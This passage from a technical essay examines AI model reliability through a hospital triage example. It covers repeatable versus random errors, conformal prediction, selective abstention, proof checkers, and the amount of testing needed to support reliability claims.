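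In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) measured the bias for numerical rules. They drew random curves of known smoothness, gave language models up to 49 points from each, and asked for the value at a new point. With more points, the models' errors generally approached those of a standard statistical method given the right assumptions about smoothness. The models' predictions fitted rough curves better than smooth ones. The measure itself caused part of this pattern, since predictions from a method built for smooth curves showed it too, and a correction reversed it in some cases. Further training on smooth curves shifted the models' bias towards them. A developer can therefore adjust the bias, but the result is a different model, which needs testing again.

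Wide training may be an advantage. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) prove that, under mild assumptions, a model can learn a task efficiently from its prompt if the task was part of its pretraining mixture. They conclude that the model mostly identifies a task from pretraining instead of learning a new one. If the mixture has a million tasks and each example rules out half of the remaining wrong ones, 30 examples leave about a 0.1% chance that any wrong task survives. A wider mixture is more likely to include the task, and doubling the number of tasks requires only one more example to keep that chance the same.

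The theorem gives no such assurance for a rule that was not in the mixture, such as one hospital's unusual way of ranking patients. To find out how well the model learns that rule, the hospital would have to test the model on prompts containing the kind of examples its nurses will use.

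## Are a deployed model's errors repeatable or random?

Most models make both repeatable and random errors, and two models with the same accuracy can make them in very different proportions. A language model normally picks each token with some randomness, so a nurse who submits the same record twice may get two different urgency levels. Resubmitting the record makes some errors disappear, but others recur every time.

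Suppose two triage models choose between "urgent" and "not urgent", and each is right 90% of the time. Model A always fails on the same tenth of patients. Model B has a 10% chance of failing on any patient, independently in every run. A hospital runs its model five times on each record:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| A single run is right | 90% | 90% |
| The majority of five runs is right | 90% | 99.1% |
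| All five runs are right | 90% | 59.0% |

A majority vote removes most of B's errors and none of A's. But if the model reassesses a patient five times during a night and every answer has to be right, B is much worse. Both models get the same score on a test that includes each question only once.

Disagreement between runs can also signal a possible error. If the hospital accepts only unanimous answers from B and sends the other 41% of patients to a doctor, about one accepted answer in 59,000 is wrong. A's answers are always unanimous, so the same rule accepts all of them, and a tenth are wrong. To avoid A's errors, the hospital has to find out which patients A gets wrong and not use it for them.

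In Floridi's formula, certainty depends on the worst input, so A has a certainty of 0 and B has a certainty of 0.9. Voting raises B's certainty to 0.991 while its inputs and outputs stay the same. So when errors are random, a hospital can increase certainty by using more computing time, without giving up any scope.

Majority voting over repeated runs, like voting over retrainings, lowers accuracy on any question that a model gets wrong more often than right. With two possible answers, a model that is right in 40% of single runs is right in only 32% of five-run votes.

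### Bias and variance without retraining

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses the bias–variance decomposition to measure how much of a model's error is random. The classical version averages over retrainings of a learner, whereas the paper averages over repeated runs of a finished model on the same question. In some tests, the worked examples in the prompt also varied between runs.

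The bias–variance decomposition over repeated runs of one model shares only its name and algebra with the decomposition over retrainings. A learner whose predictions vary a lot between retrainings can still produce a model that gives the same answer every time, and that model's error over repeated runs is all bias. A developer therefore can't use variance over runs to determine whether a less flexible learner or more training data would help.

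For multiple-choice questions, each run gives a probability to every option. The penalty is again log₂(1/q), where q is the probability of the right answer. To average the runs, take the mean logarithm of each option's probability, turn the results back into probabilities and rescale them to add up to 1. Call this average prediction m, and a single run's prediction f. Then

average penalty = log₂(1/m(right answer)) + average of KL(m ‖ f),

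where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term plays the part of squared bias and the second that of variance. *Error-incoherence* is the variance as a share of the total penalty, with both summed over all questions.

For example, suppose a question has two options, and one run gives the right answer a probability of 90% while another gives it 10%. The average prediction gives it 50%, so the bias term is 1 bit. The average penalty is 1.74 bits, which leaves 0.74 bits for variance, or 42% of the total. If the two runs had given the right answer 99% and 1%, variance's share would be 70%, although the model would still favour the right answer in half its runs. The measure therefore depends on how confident the answers are as well as how often they change. Hägele and colleagues report qualitatively similar results with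 two other decompositions, one of which counts only wrong answers.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which are now old. They ran each question at least 30 times. The questions covered difficult science (the GPQA benchmark), general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and AI safety.

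In every setting, the random share of the error grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the group also compared runs on the same question. Runs of above-median length had a much higher random share than shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects that a long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the available options than a short one. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models. This weakens the causal claim, but a hospital could still use the correlation by having its software rerun a question whenever the model's reasoning is unusually long.

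The effect of model size was less clear. In Qwen3 models, the random share of error fell with size on easy MMLU questions and rose on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a toy experiment, the group trained transformers of several sizes to imitate an algorithm that steps towards a function's lowest point. Larger networks had less of both kinds of error, but bias fell faster than variance.

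The blogger RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, replied that most of the experiments showed no increase in incoherence with model size. He also objected that incoherence is a share of the error and doesn't measure how large the error is. To illustrate the second point, suppose a small model always fails on 40 of 100 questions and fails a tenth of the time on each of ten others. A larger model fixes 39 of the 40 and is otherwise the same. It makes an average of 2 errors per hundred answers instead of 41, but error-incoherence, calculated by counting wrong answers, rises from 2% to 50%.

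*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the raw data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and found that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend. In replies to RobertM's post, members of the original team accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and one suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. They still hold that the effect of length is very robust and that greater size doesn't reliably reduce the random share of error. The re-analysis and the team's claims can both be true, but a buyer needs to know the amounts of repeatable and random error, not just their ratio.

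The result on repetition is the least controversial because theory predicts it. The group collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities from up to 32 runs at a time. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of runs averaged, and bias stayed the same. The group notes that averaging is often impractical for a system that acts in the world, since some actions can't be undone, such as an infusion pump delivering a dose.

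### Errors that come back

Several studies from 2026 looked for repeated errors. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took school maths problems and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They tested three small models, taking a majority vote over up to 24 answers. On some problems, 81% to 86% of a model's failures had the same value for one of the numbers. For instance, in a problem about mixing sugar and water, Qwen2.5-Math-7B usually failed when the recipe had exactly one part water, because it needlessly converted cups into teaspoons. Failures became more concentrated on such values when the vote included more answers, because voting filtered out random errors. A dosing model with a similar fault might miscalculate the dose for every child of a certain weight, and asking it again wouldn't correct the error.

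In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models had to follow paths through an image and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of a model both failed on the same image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. There are too many possible sequences for chance to explain this agreement.

*MortarBench* (2026) gave models two sets of documents for each question about a mortgage application. An error on the first set made an error on the second between 3 and 10.7 times as likely. The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs rather than chance, but random errors can produce the same pattern. If a model guesses with a 50% chance of being right on a tenth of the questions and always answers the rest correctly, an error on the first set makes an error on the second 19 times as likely. The ratio therefore shows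 only that some questions are harder than others. It would be evidence of a repeatable mistake if a model gave the same wrong answer with both sets.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

The best evidence on current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, and those within a family differ in details such as names or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best models were right in 96% to 98% of single runs. The chance that a model would get all four questions in a family right in four runs each averaged only 86%.

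Part of this drop follows from the scoring rule, since one failure in 16 runs fails the whole family. The size of the drop shows whether a model's errors are random or repeatable. A model that is right in 97.8% of runs should pass about 70% of families if its errors are purely random, and about 91.5% if it always fails on the same questions and these are spread evenly over the families. GPT-6.2 Astra was right in 97.8% of runs and passed 92.4% of families, so nearly all its errors must be repeatable. Its other scores are consistent with this. On a given question, it had a 97.9% chance of being right at least once in four runs and a 97.5% chance of being right all four times, so taking a majority vote would barely improve its accuracy.

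Weaker models had far more random errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered 68.7% of questions correctly in a single run, 83.6% at least once in four runs, and 52.6% in all four. Across the 18 models, about half of the failures to pass a whole family came from questions that the model failed in all six runs, and the other half came from inconsistent answers.

More reasoning mostly removed random errors. GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of being right four times in a row was 90.7% at low effort and 97.5% with more reasoning, but its chance of being right at least once in four was 97.9% either way. This fits Hägele and colleagues' earlier finding that larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced the random share of error for every model they tested except Sonnet 4. Extra reasoning did little for mistakes in reading images, which made up 73% of all wrong answers. Going from low to high effort raised the share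 of mathematical and symbolic families that Gemini 4 Carbon passed from 55.1% to 97.5%, but raised the share of visual families only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

For the 12 best models, most families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. Changing a question slightly may therefore work where repeating it doesn't, although some questions in a family have different answers, so they are more than rewordings. Adding a second model as a check would be of limited help, because different models often failed on the same question. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one.

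Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one earlier model fail, so the error rates are higher than they would be for ordinary easy questions. This selection may also have favoured mistakes that repeat.

### Agents

An agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks (the GAIA benchmark) and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks (τ-bench). If a model succeeds on a task with probability p, its *outcome consistency* on that task is

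(2p − 1)².

Outcome consistency is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Triage model A would have an outcome consistency of 1 and model B of 0.64, although they are equally accurate. A model that fails at everything also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

Outcome consistency was modest for all 15 models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. The group turned off random token sampling where it could, but results still varied, which it attributes to causes such as rounding differences on busy servers. A hospital therefore can't make an agent repeatable just by changing that setting, and if it could, the agent's random errors would recur on every run.

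The group also combined consistency with robustness to changed conditions and the accuracy of a model's stated confidence. This combined score improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, while task accuracy rose much more. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on its autonomy. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest can be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but may be unacceptable when working unsupervised.

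These agents were much less consistent than the best models in *Humanity's First Exam*, and task length is a likely reason. A small difference early in a long task can change every later step, while a question about mugs needs only a short answer. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

### Does consistency depend on scope?

These studies vary the difficulty and length of tasks and the size of models, but not the range of tasks a model is offered for. Hägele and colleagues suggest that broader capabilities might make consistent behaviour harder to train, because models can get into more situations and take more actions. They did not test this experimentally.

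Rabanser and colleagues tested the same general-purpose models on customer-service tasks and the open-ended GAIA tasks, and found that reliability improved more on the customer-service tasks. They suggest that structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, but mention difficulty as another possible cause. If structure is the cause, a hospital could benefit by giving a general-purpose model a narrow, well-defined job.

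Graham and colleagues come closer to comparing broad and narrow training. They wrote 175 clear questions, many with high stakes, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times and used another model to sort the answers into contradictory positions. Answers from the 16 general-purpose models contained the equivalent of 1.06 equally common positions per question. The figure was about 2.4 for a version of GPT-4.1 that the group had trained further on insecure code. Versions trained further on politically slanted economics answers were also less consistent than the original, but mixing ordinary material into the same training restored their consistency.

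In this experiment, narrow training made a model less consistent and broader training restored its consistency, which is the opposite of what the certainty–scope trade-off would suggest. But the narrow data were deliberately bad or slanted, and there were only a few trials, so a model trained further on good triage records might not have the same problem. The test also detects only contradictions, so triage model A, which is wrong about the same patients every time, would get a perfect score.

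## Does a guarantee for the whole range hold in each part of it?

A guarantee for the whole range usually doesn't hold in each part of it, because a system can have high average accuracy and still fail every time in one part. A model that is right 99% of the time could be wrong about every cardiology question if cardiology makes up 1% of its use. Triage model A is right 90% of the time but always fails on the same tenth of patients, and that tenth could include all the infants.

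An average does put some limit on the error in each part:

error in the part ≤ overall error / the part's share of all use.

If the overall error is 1%, a domain that accounts for a fifth of all use has an error of at most 5%. This limit rises as the domain's share shrinks. Suppose one in 10,000 requests to a chatbot concerns triage. A hospital could deduce from the overall error alone that the chatbot gets at least 99% of these right only if that error were at most one in a million. The chatbot may well be that accurate at triage even if its overall error is higher, but the hospital couldn't tell from the overall figure.

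### Ranges with a guaranteed hit rate

*Conformal prediction* turns any model's outputs into ranges or sets of answers with a guaranteed *hit rate*, the probability that the range or set contains the right answer. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a doctor who wants to tell a patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure.

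In the simplest version, the hospital takes 99 past patients whose records were not used to train the model and measures how far the model's prediction was from the true value for each. It takes the 90th smallest of these errors, say 6 mmHg. For every new patient, the doctor gives the model's prediction plus or minus 6 mmHg. If the new patient comes from the same population, their error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 errors. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is among the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the true value.

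The argument requires no assumptions about the drug or the model. A bad model gets the same hit rate as a good one, but its ranges are wider. However, the guarantee holds only on average over patients. As Barber and colleagues point out, a doctor whose ranges have a 95% hit rate could be wrong about every patient under 25, as long as the rate for older patients is high enough to keep the average at 95%.

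### No guarantee for every individual

Patients would prefer a hit rate that holds for people exactly like them. Vladimir Vovk, in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, in a 2014 paper, proved that no method can guarantee this without assumptions and still be informative.

The reason is close to the no-free-lunch argument. Suppose patients' measurements are so precise that no two patients match, and a method gives each new patient a set of urgency levels from 1 to 5. For one new patient, imagine a second world that differs from ours only in that all patients within a tiny distance of this one have level 5. If the distance is small enough, the hospital's data almost certainly include nobody that close, so the data and the method's set would be the same in both worlds. For a 90% guarantee to hold for this patient in the second world,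 the set must include level 5 at least 90% of the time. The same reasoning applies to the other four levels, so the set must contain at least 4.5 of the five levels on average, which tells the doctor almost nothing. If the outcome is a number with no upper limit, the predicted range must be infinitely wide on average.

The theorem doesn't apply to inputs that recur exactly, such as a question that thousands of users type word for word. It limits narrow tools as well as broad ones, so a tool that predicts the effect of a single drug faces the same limit as a chatbot. Assumptions can also get round the limit. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review, describes a method by Lei and Wasserman with a hit rate that holds within local regions for any amount of data. Under mild conditions on how outcomes vary, the hit rate for each individual approaches the promised rate as the data grow.

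Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could at least guarantee 95% in every group that makes up 10% or more of the patients. One way is to aim for 99.5% overall, since the inequality for averages then limits the error in any such group to 5%. They prove that essentially no method can provide this guarantee with narrower ranges than that approach gives.

A guarantee for every group is hard to meet because it covers even groups drawn around the failures. Suppose a patient's record fully determines the outcome, and the method misses 1% of patients. Those patients and another 9% form a group of the required size, with a hit rate of only 90%. To reach 95% in every such group, the method can miss at most 0.5% of all patients. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, raising the overall rate from 95% to 99.5% makes the ranges 43% wider. Protecting groups as small as 1% of patients requires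 an overall rate of 99.95%, which makes the ranges 78% wider than at 95%. The increase can be far larger if extreme errors are more common than in a bell curve.

### Groups named in advance

A hospital can avoid this problem by defining groups, such as infants and adults with heart disease, before it looks at the results, and then running the method separately on each group. Statisticians call this "Mondrian" conformal prediction. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists it among the current ways to partly get round the impossibility.

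A guarantee for each group requires more data, because each group needs its own held-out records. A useful range needs at least 9 records for a 90% hit rate, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With 50 groups, a 99% guarantee for each needs at least 4,950 records instead of 99. If infants are 1% of patients and the hospital draws records at random, it needs about 9,900 records to find 99 infants. With the minimum number of records, the largest error in the sample sets the width of the range, so most users would want more records.

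Vovk's paper also covers groups that depend on the right answer. A hospital could calibrate on past emergencies alone, so that the sets include "emergency" for at least 99% of new emergencies. This suits triage, where missed emergencies do the most harm. If the model is poor at recognising emergencies, the sets for many healthy patients will include "emergency" too.

Groups may overlap, as when an infant has asthma. Barber and colleagues' method then works out a range for each group the patient belongs to and uses the widest. The data it needs grow roughly in proportion to the *VC dimension* of the collection of groups, and in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of patients. The VC dimension measures how flexible the collection is, as the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every subset. It is 21 for groups of the form "everyone within some distance of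 a given patient", with 20 measurements per patient. If the VC dimension is more than about twice the number of records, then for a slightly stronger form of the guarantee, no method improves on raising the overall hit rate.

None of these requirements depends on how many subjects the model can discuss. A hospital that wants guarantees for three groups of emergency patients needs the same minimum number of records for a general-purpose model as for a triage tool. A developer who wants to promise a hit rate in every domain where people use the model needs records from each of those domains. In both cases, the guarantee no longer holds if new users differ from those in the records.

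### Declining to answer

A conformal set lists several answers when the system is unsure. In *selective prediction*, the system declines to answer instead. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970 on how to weigh errors against refusals. The two standard measures of selective prediction are *coverage*, the share of inputs that the system answers, and *selective risk*, the error rate among those answers.

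Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. Its developer adds a confidence score and has the system answer only the 600 questions with the highest scores:

| Quality of the score | Answered | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score, everything answered | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Unrelated to correctness | 600 | about 60 | about 10% |
| Good | 600 | 6 | 1% |
| Perfect | 900 | 0 | 0% |

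With the good score, the system avoids 94 mistakes but withholds 306 right answers. Each cut-off gives a different pair of coverage and risk, and these pairs form the *risk–coverage curve*.

According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener showed in 2010 that a learner can avoid errors altogether, while its coverage approaches 100% as the data grow, if the labels contain no noise and it has a finite list of candidate rules. The learner keeps every rule that fits all its training examples and answers only when they all agree. For example, suppose patients are urgent above some unknown heart rate. If the highest rate among the non-urgent records is 112 and the lowest among the urgent ones is 125, the learner answers "not urgent" up to 112 and "urgent" from 125, and declines to answer in between. Every answer it gives is right, and the gap shrinks as more records are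 added.

The guarantee depends on which rules are on the list. If the list contains every conceivable rule, as in the no-free-lunch theorems, the remaining rules disagree about every unseen input. A learner that makes no assumptions can therefore be certain only by declining to answer on every unseen input.

Floridi suggests that evaluators report a pair, "(coverage, confidence)", instead of a single score. The risk–coverage curve is similar and shows a real trade-off, since a given model with a useful confidence score can usually lower its error rate by answering fewer questions. But Floridi uses "coverage" for the range of situations a system handles, while on the curve it means the share of questions answered within a fixed range. A narrow triage tool also has a risk–coverage curve, and a better model, broad or narrow, can have lower risk at every level of coverage.

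### Thresholds for language models

A low selective risk in one sample doesn't guarantee the same risk on new questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a simple remedy. The developer measures the error rate on held-out questions at each possible cut-off and calculates its upper confidence limit. The developer then chooses the most permissive cut-off with a limit below the target. With 6 errors in 600 answers, the 95% limit is just under 2%, so a developer who had fixed that cut-off in advance could promise an error rate of at most 2%, but not 1%.

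This guarantee is also an average. If 20 of the 600 answers concerned infants and all 6 errors were among them, the risk for infants would be 30%. The system might also decline nearly every question about infants, and then its low risk would not help a children's ward. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) applies the named-group remedy to selective prediction.

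A confidence score that works in one domain may fail in another. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested small language models that checked their own answers. The baseline score was the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the self-check cut the error of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters from 36.9% to 27.1% when the model answered 80% of questions. If the user accepted a 10% error rate, the model could answer 46.3% of questions instead of 0.9%. On TruthfulQA, which has questions that invite popular misconceptions, the self-check reduced the error at 80% coverage only from 44.4% to 39.5%. Summing the log-probabilities reduced it further, to 37.5%, so a developer who chose the self-check for its ARC-Challenge results would have picked the worse score for TruthfulQA.

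Developers can also train a model to decline. This gives one point, rather than a whole curve, of error rate against the share of questions answered, so it is easy to compare the model unfairly with a method that answers more often. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore adjusts the other method's cut-off until both answer the same share of questions, then compares their error rates.

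### Are easy questions safe?

Users might hope to do the selecting themselves by trusting a model only with easy questions. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether this would work with 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models from 2020 to 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and edits to text or data. The researchers rated each question's difficulty as the percentage of people they expected to fail it, and sorted the models' replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

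Larger models and models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers, but they still made mistakes on questions that almost anyone would find easy. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on medium and hard questions, and no LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest ones right. The main exception was GPT-4 on science questions, which it answered almost perfectly up to medium difficulty.

The early models often failed to give any usable answer. Instruction training largely fixed this, but many of the answers models gave instead were plausible and wrong. The later models also didn't decline much more often as questions got harder. In a second study, people judged whether models' answers were correct, and they often accepted wrong ones. The models and the people both made few mistakes only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple.

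The paper's title overstates this evidence, since the share of correct answers rose. Users' ability to tell in advance which answers to trust did not improve. The study also left out models that use tools or long reasoning. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these anecdotes don't show how common the failures were.

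Results from Kelly and colleagues in November 2026 suggest that the problem is now much smaller but has not disappeared. Four people attempted the original question in each family of questions. The 18 models were right 89% of the time on average on questions that all four people solved, against 93% on questions that one person missed. So even now, a question that is easy for people isn't necessarily safe to give to a model. The rates are weak evidence about ordinary use because of how the group chose its questions.

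The type of question was a better predictor. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of families overall, but it passed nearly all the mathematical and symbolic families and failed about three in ten visual ones, so the overall rate was a poor estimate for both groups. People showed the opposite pattern in a larger set of candidate questions and were most accurate on images.

Modern models still rarely decline to answer. In Kelly and colleagues' data, only 4% of the wrong answers were noncommittal. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The group didn't measure how often the models hedged when they were right, so it is unclear whether users could treat hedging as a warning.

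### Checking the output instead of the model

In some domains, software can check each answer, so the user doesn't need a guarantee about the model. Floridi contrasts two systems that seem to illustrate the trade-off. Coq, a proof assistant, checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It is certain but, on Floridi's account, narrow. AlphaCode, a model that DeepMind introduced in 2022, writes programs for a wide variety of problems, but people have to test or review the programs.

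Developers now combine the two kinds of system. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A model found the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a proof assistant, followed the next day. Lean's *kernel*, the small core that does the checking, accepts a proof only if every step follows, so any mistakes the model made along the way would not affect the result.

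Combining a model with a proof checker gives selective prediction with a perfect selector. Suppose the model has a one in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. In 5,000 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one valid proof. The checker rejects every failed attempt, so failures use computing time but the system never presents an invalid proof, although it sometimes presents none.

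The certainty of a checked proof doesn't carry over to the model's other work. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from an unreleased OpenAI model, marks which groups of papers have a Lean version. OpenAI warns in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The same model produced both kinds of result, but readers have much better reason to rely on the checked ones.

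Floridi also proposes combining certain and uncertain parts, but arranges them differently. His example is a car with a verified braking controller and a neural network that interprets the camera images. The controller's guarantee covers only its response to the network's output. If the network misses a pedestrian, the car won't brake even if the controller works perfectly. In the mathematical case, the uncertain part comes first and nothing reaches the user as proved until the checker accepts it.

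### What a checker can miss

A checker compares an answer with a formal statement, which may not match what people meant. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) collects 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, from number theory to quantum theory. Its contributors have corrected 291 that did not match the intended mathematics. Sometimes the translation into Lean was wrong, and sometimes the original text left out a condition that mathematicians take for granted. One problem posed by Paul Erdős needed several extra conditions, which people noticed only when they tried to formalise it.

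AI systems help find such errors, because an unexpectedly easy proof or disproof often means that the statement is wrong. But they can also miss them. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports three false statements that an AI agent failed to catch in several rounds of reviewing its own work. The agent kept trying to prove them, making larger and larger changes to its proofs, until a person constructed counterexamples.

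It helps if somebody else writes the statement beforehand. For example, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time if an outside force acts on the fluid. Its Lean proof used the statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, with only technical adjustments. Mathematicians can also check a short statement far more easily than a long proof.

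Specifications for software are harder to get right. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) examined a set of programming tasks with reference specifications in Lean and found 80 with faults. In 48 of these, the fault came from a peculiarity of Lean, such as missing parentheses that changed the meaning of a formula. In 21, the specification reflected a misreading of the task. Even a plain description can be ambiguous, as in one task that required dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy without making clear whether "3" was acceptable for March. Large projects have the same difficulty. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), the team that verified the seL4 kernel had to revise its specification many times before it matched the intended behaviour.

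Most domains, including triage, have no complete checker, because nobody can write down formally what counts as a right answer. A hospital can still check parts of an answer. For example, simple software could multiply a child's weight by the maximum dose of paracetamol per kilogram and block any reply that recommends more. This would work for any chatbot, however wide its range of topics, and the hospital could prove that no dose above the limit for the recorded weight reaches a parent. But if the parent of a twelve-kilogram child enters the weight in pounds, as 26, the software will allow more than twice the safe dose.

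## How much evidence does a claim of reliability in one domain need?

To show with 95% confidence that a triage model misjudges fewer than 1 patient in 10,000, a hospital has to test it on about 30,000 patients without seeing a mistake. A developer who makes the same claim for each of 40 separate domains needs about 1.2 million tests without a mistake. The broader claim requires more evidence even if the model is equally accurate in all 40 domains.

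### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on each case with probability p, independently of the other cases. The chance that it gets through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is below 5%, a model this bad would have needed a lot of luck to pass, so the hospital can rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence. Setting the chance equal to 5% gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

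For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, a system that passes 300 tests without a failure probably has a failure rate below 1%, and one that passes 30,000 probably has a rate below 1 in 10,000.

A good model can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 30,000, a third of the rate the hospital allows, it has only a 37% chance of handling 30,000 cases without a mistake. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 580,000. The hospital can instead decide in advance to tolerate one failure, which requires about 47,000 cases, or two, which requires about 63,000.

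The cases also have to be independent and come from the kind of patients the model will be used on. Running 300 cases a hundred times each doesn't amount to 30,000 independent trials, because the model may give the same wrong answer to a case every time. The result applies only to the version of the model the hospital tested.

### Forty domains

If a developer promises only an average failure rate of 0.01% over all uses, 30,000 randomly drawn cases without a failure are enough evidence, however many domains there are. With 40 equally common domains, that is about 750 cases in each. By the rule of three, 750 cases without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.4% on a domain's failure rate, 40 times the promised average.

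To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 in each of 40 domains, a developer needs 30,000 test cases without a failure in each one. The 95% confidence then applies to each domain separately. A model whose true failure rate was exactly 1 in 10,000 everywhere would have a 5% chance of passing in each domain, so it would pass in about two of the 40 on average. To be 95% confident about all 40 at once, the developer can divide the 5% risk equally among the domains. That requires about 67,000 test cases without a failure per domain, or 2.7 million in total.

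Computers can easily generate a million answers, but somebody has to judge them. If a specialist needs two minutes per case, 30,000 cases take 1,000 hours and 1.2 million take 40,000 hours, which is more than 20 years of one person's work.

As with conformal hit rates, a broader claim needs more testing, however broad the model is. Forty makers of specialised tools would together need the same 1.2 million test cases. The developer of a general-purpose model is worse off only because it must pay for all the cases itself or leave some domains untested.

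### Failure rates too low to test

Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models, with targets far stricter than 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a common requirement for airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

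Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as the software runs. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, the chance that software lasts a further time t, after running for a time t₀ without failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is 1/2, so 1,000 hours without failure give only even odds of another 1,000, and even odds of a billion more require a billion hours of observation. Only a strong prior belief can justify a shorter test. To expect a million hours without failure after a thousand-hour test, an observer essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test starts.

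In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test highly reliable software. If software has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. Engineers testing ten copies at once would wait an average of 114,155 years for the first failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies.

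Butler and Finelli also calculate that a system that receives one input a month in use, but can be tested on ten inputs a second, would need only 16 days of testing. A language model is closer to this case than a flight controller is, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and test a year's worth of triage cases in an afternoon. But Butler and Finelli add that testers must also determine whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. For medical advice, checking the outputs is nearly all the work.

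Fixing faults improves reliability more and more slowly. In one set of data that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, engineers repaired a command-and-control system after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, a factor of 3.6, while the total testing time grew by a factor of nearly 12. The faults that show up most often get fixed first, and the remaining ones show up rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so strictly the engineers need another long failure-free run after every change. Developers of general-purpose models often replace the whole model within months.

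An engineer might point to a good track record with similar products instead. If n earlier products from the same process all met the target, and the engineer knew nothing else, the chance that the next one does is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After ten successes, there is still an 8% chance that the eleventh product falls short. Even that figure assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that no measure of similarity between software products exists to support the assumption. They conclude that a good process combined with a long test without failures justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but also notes that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

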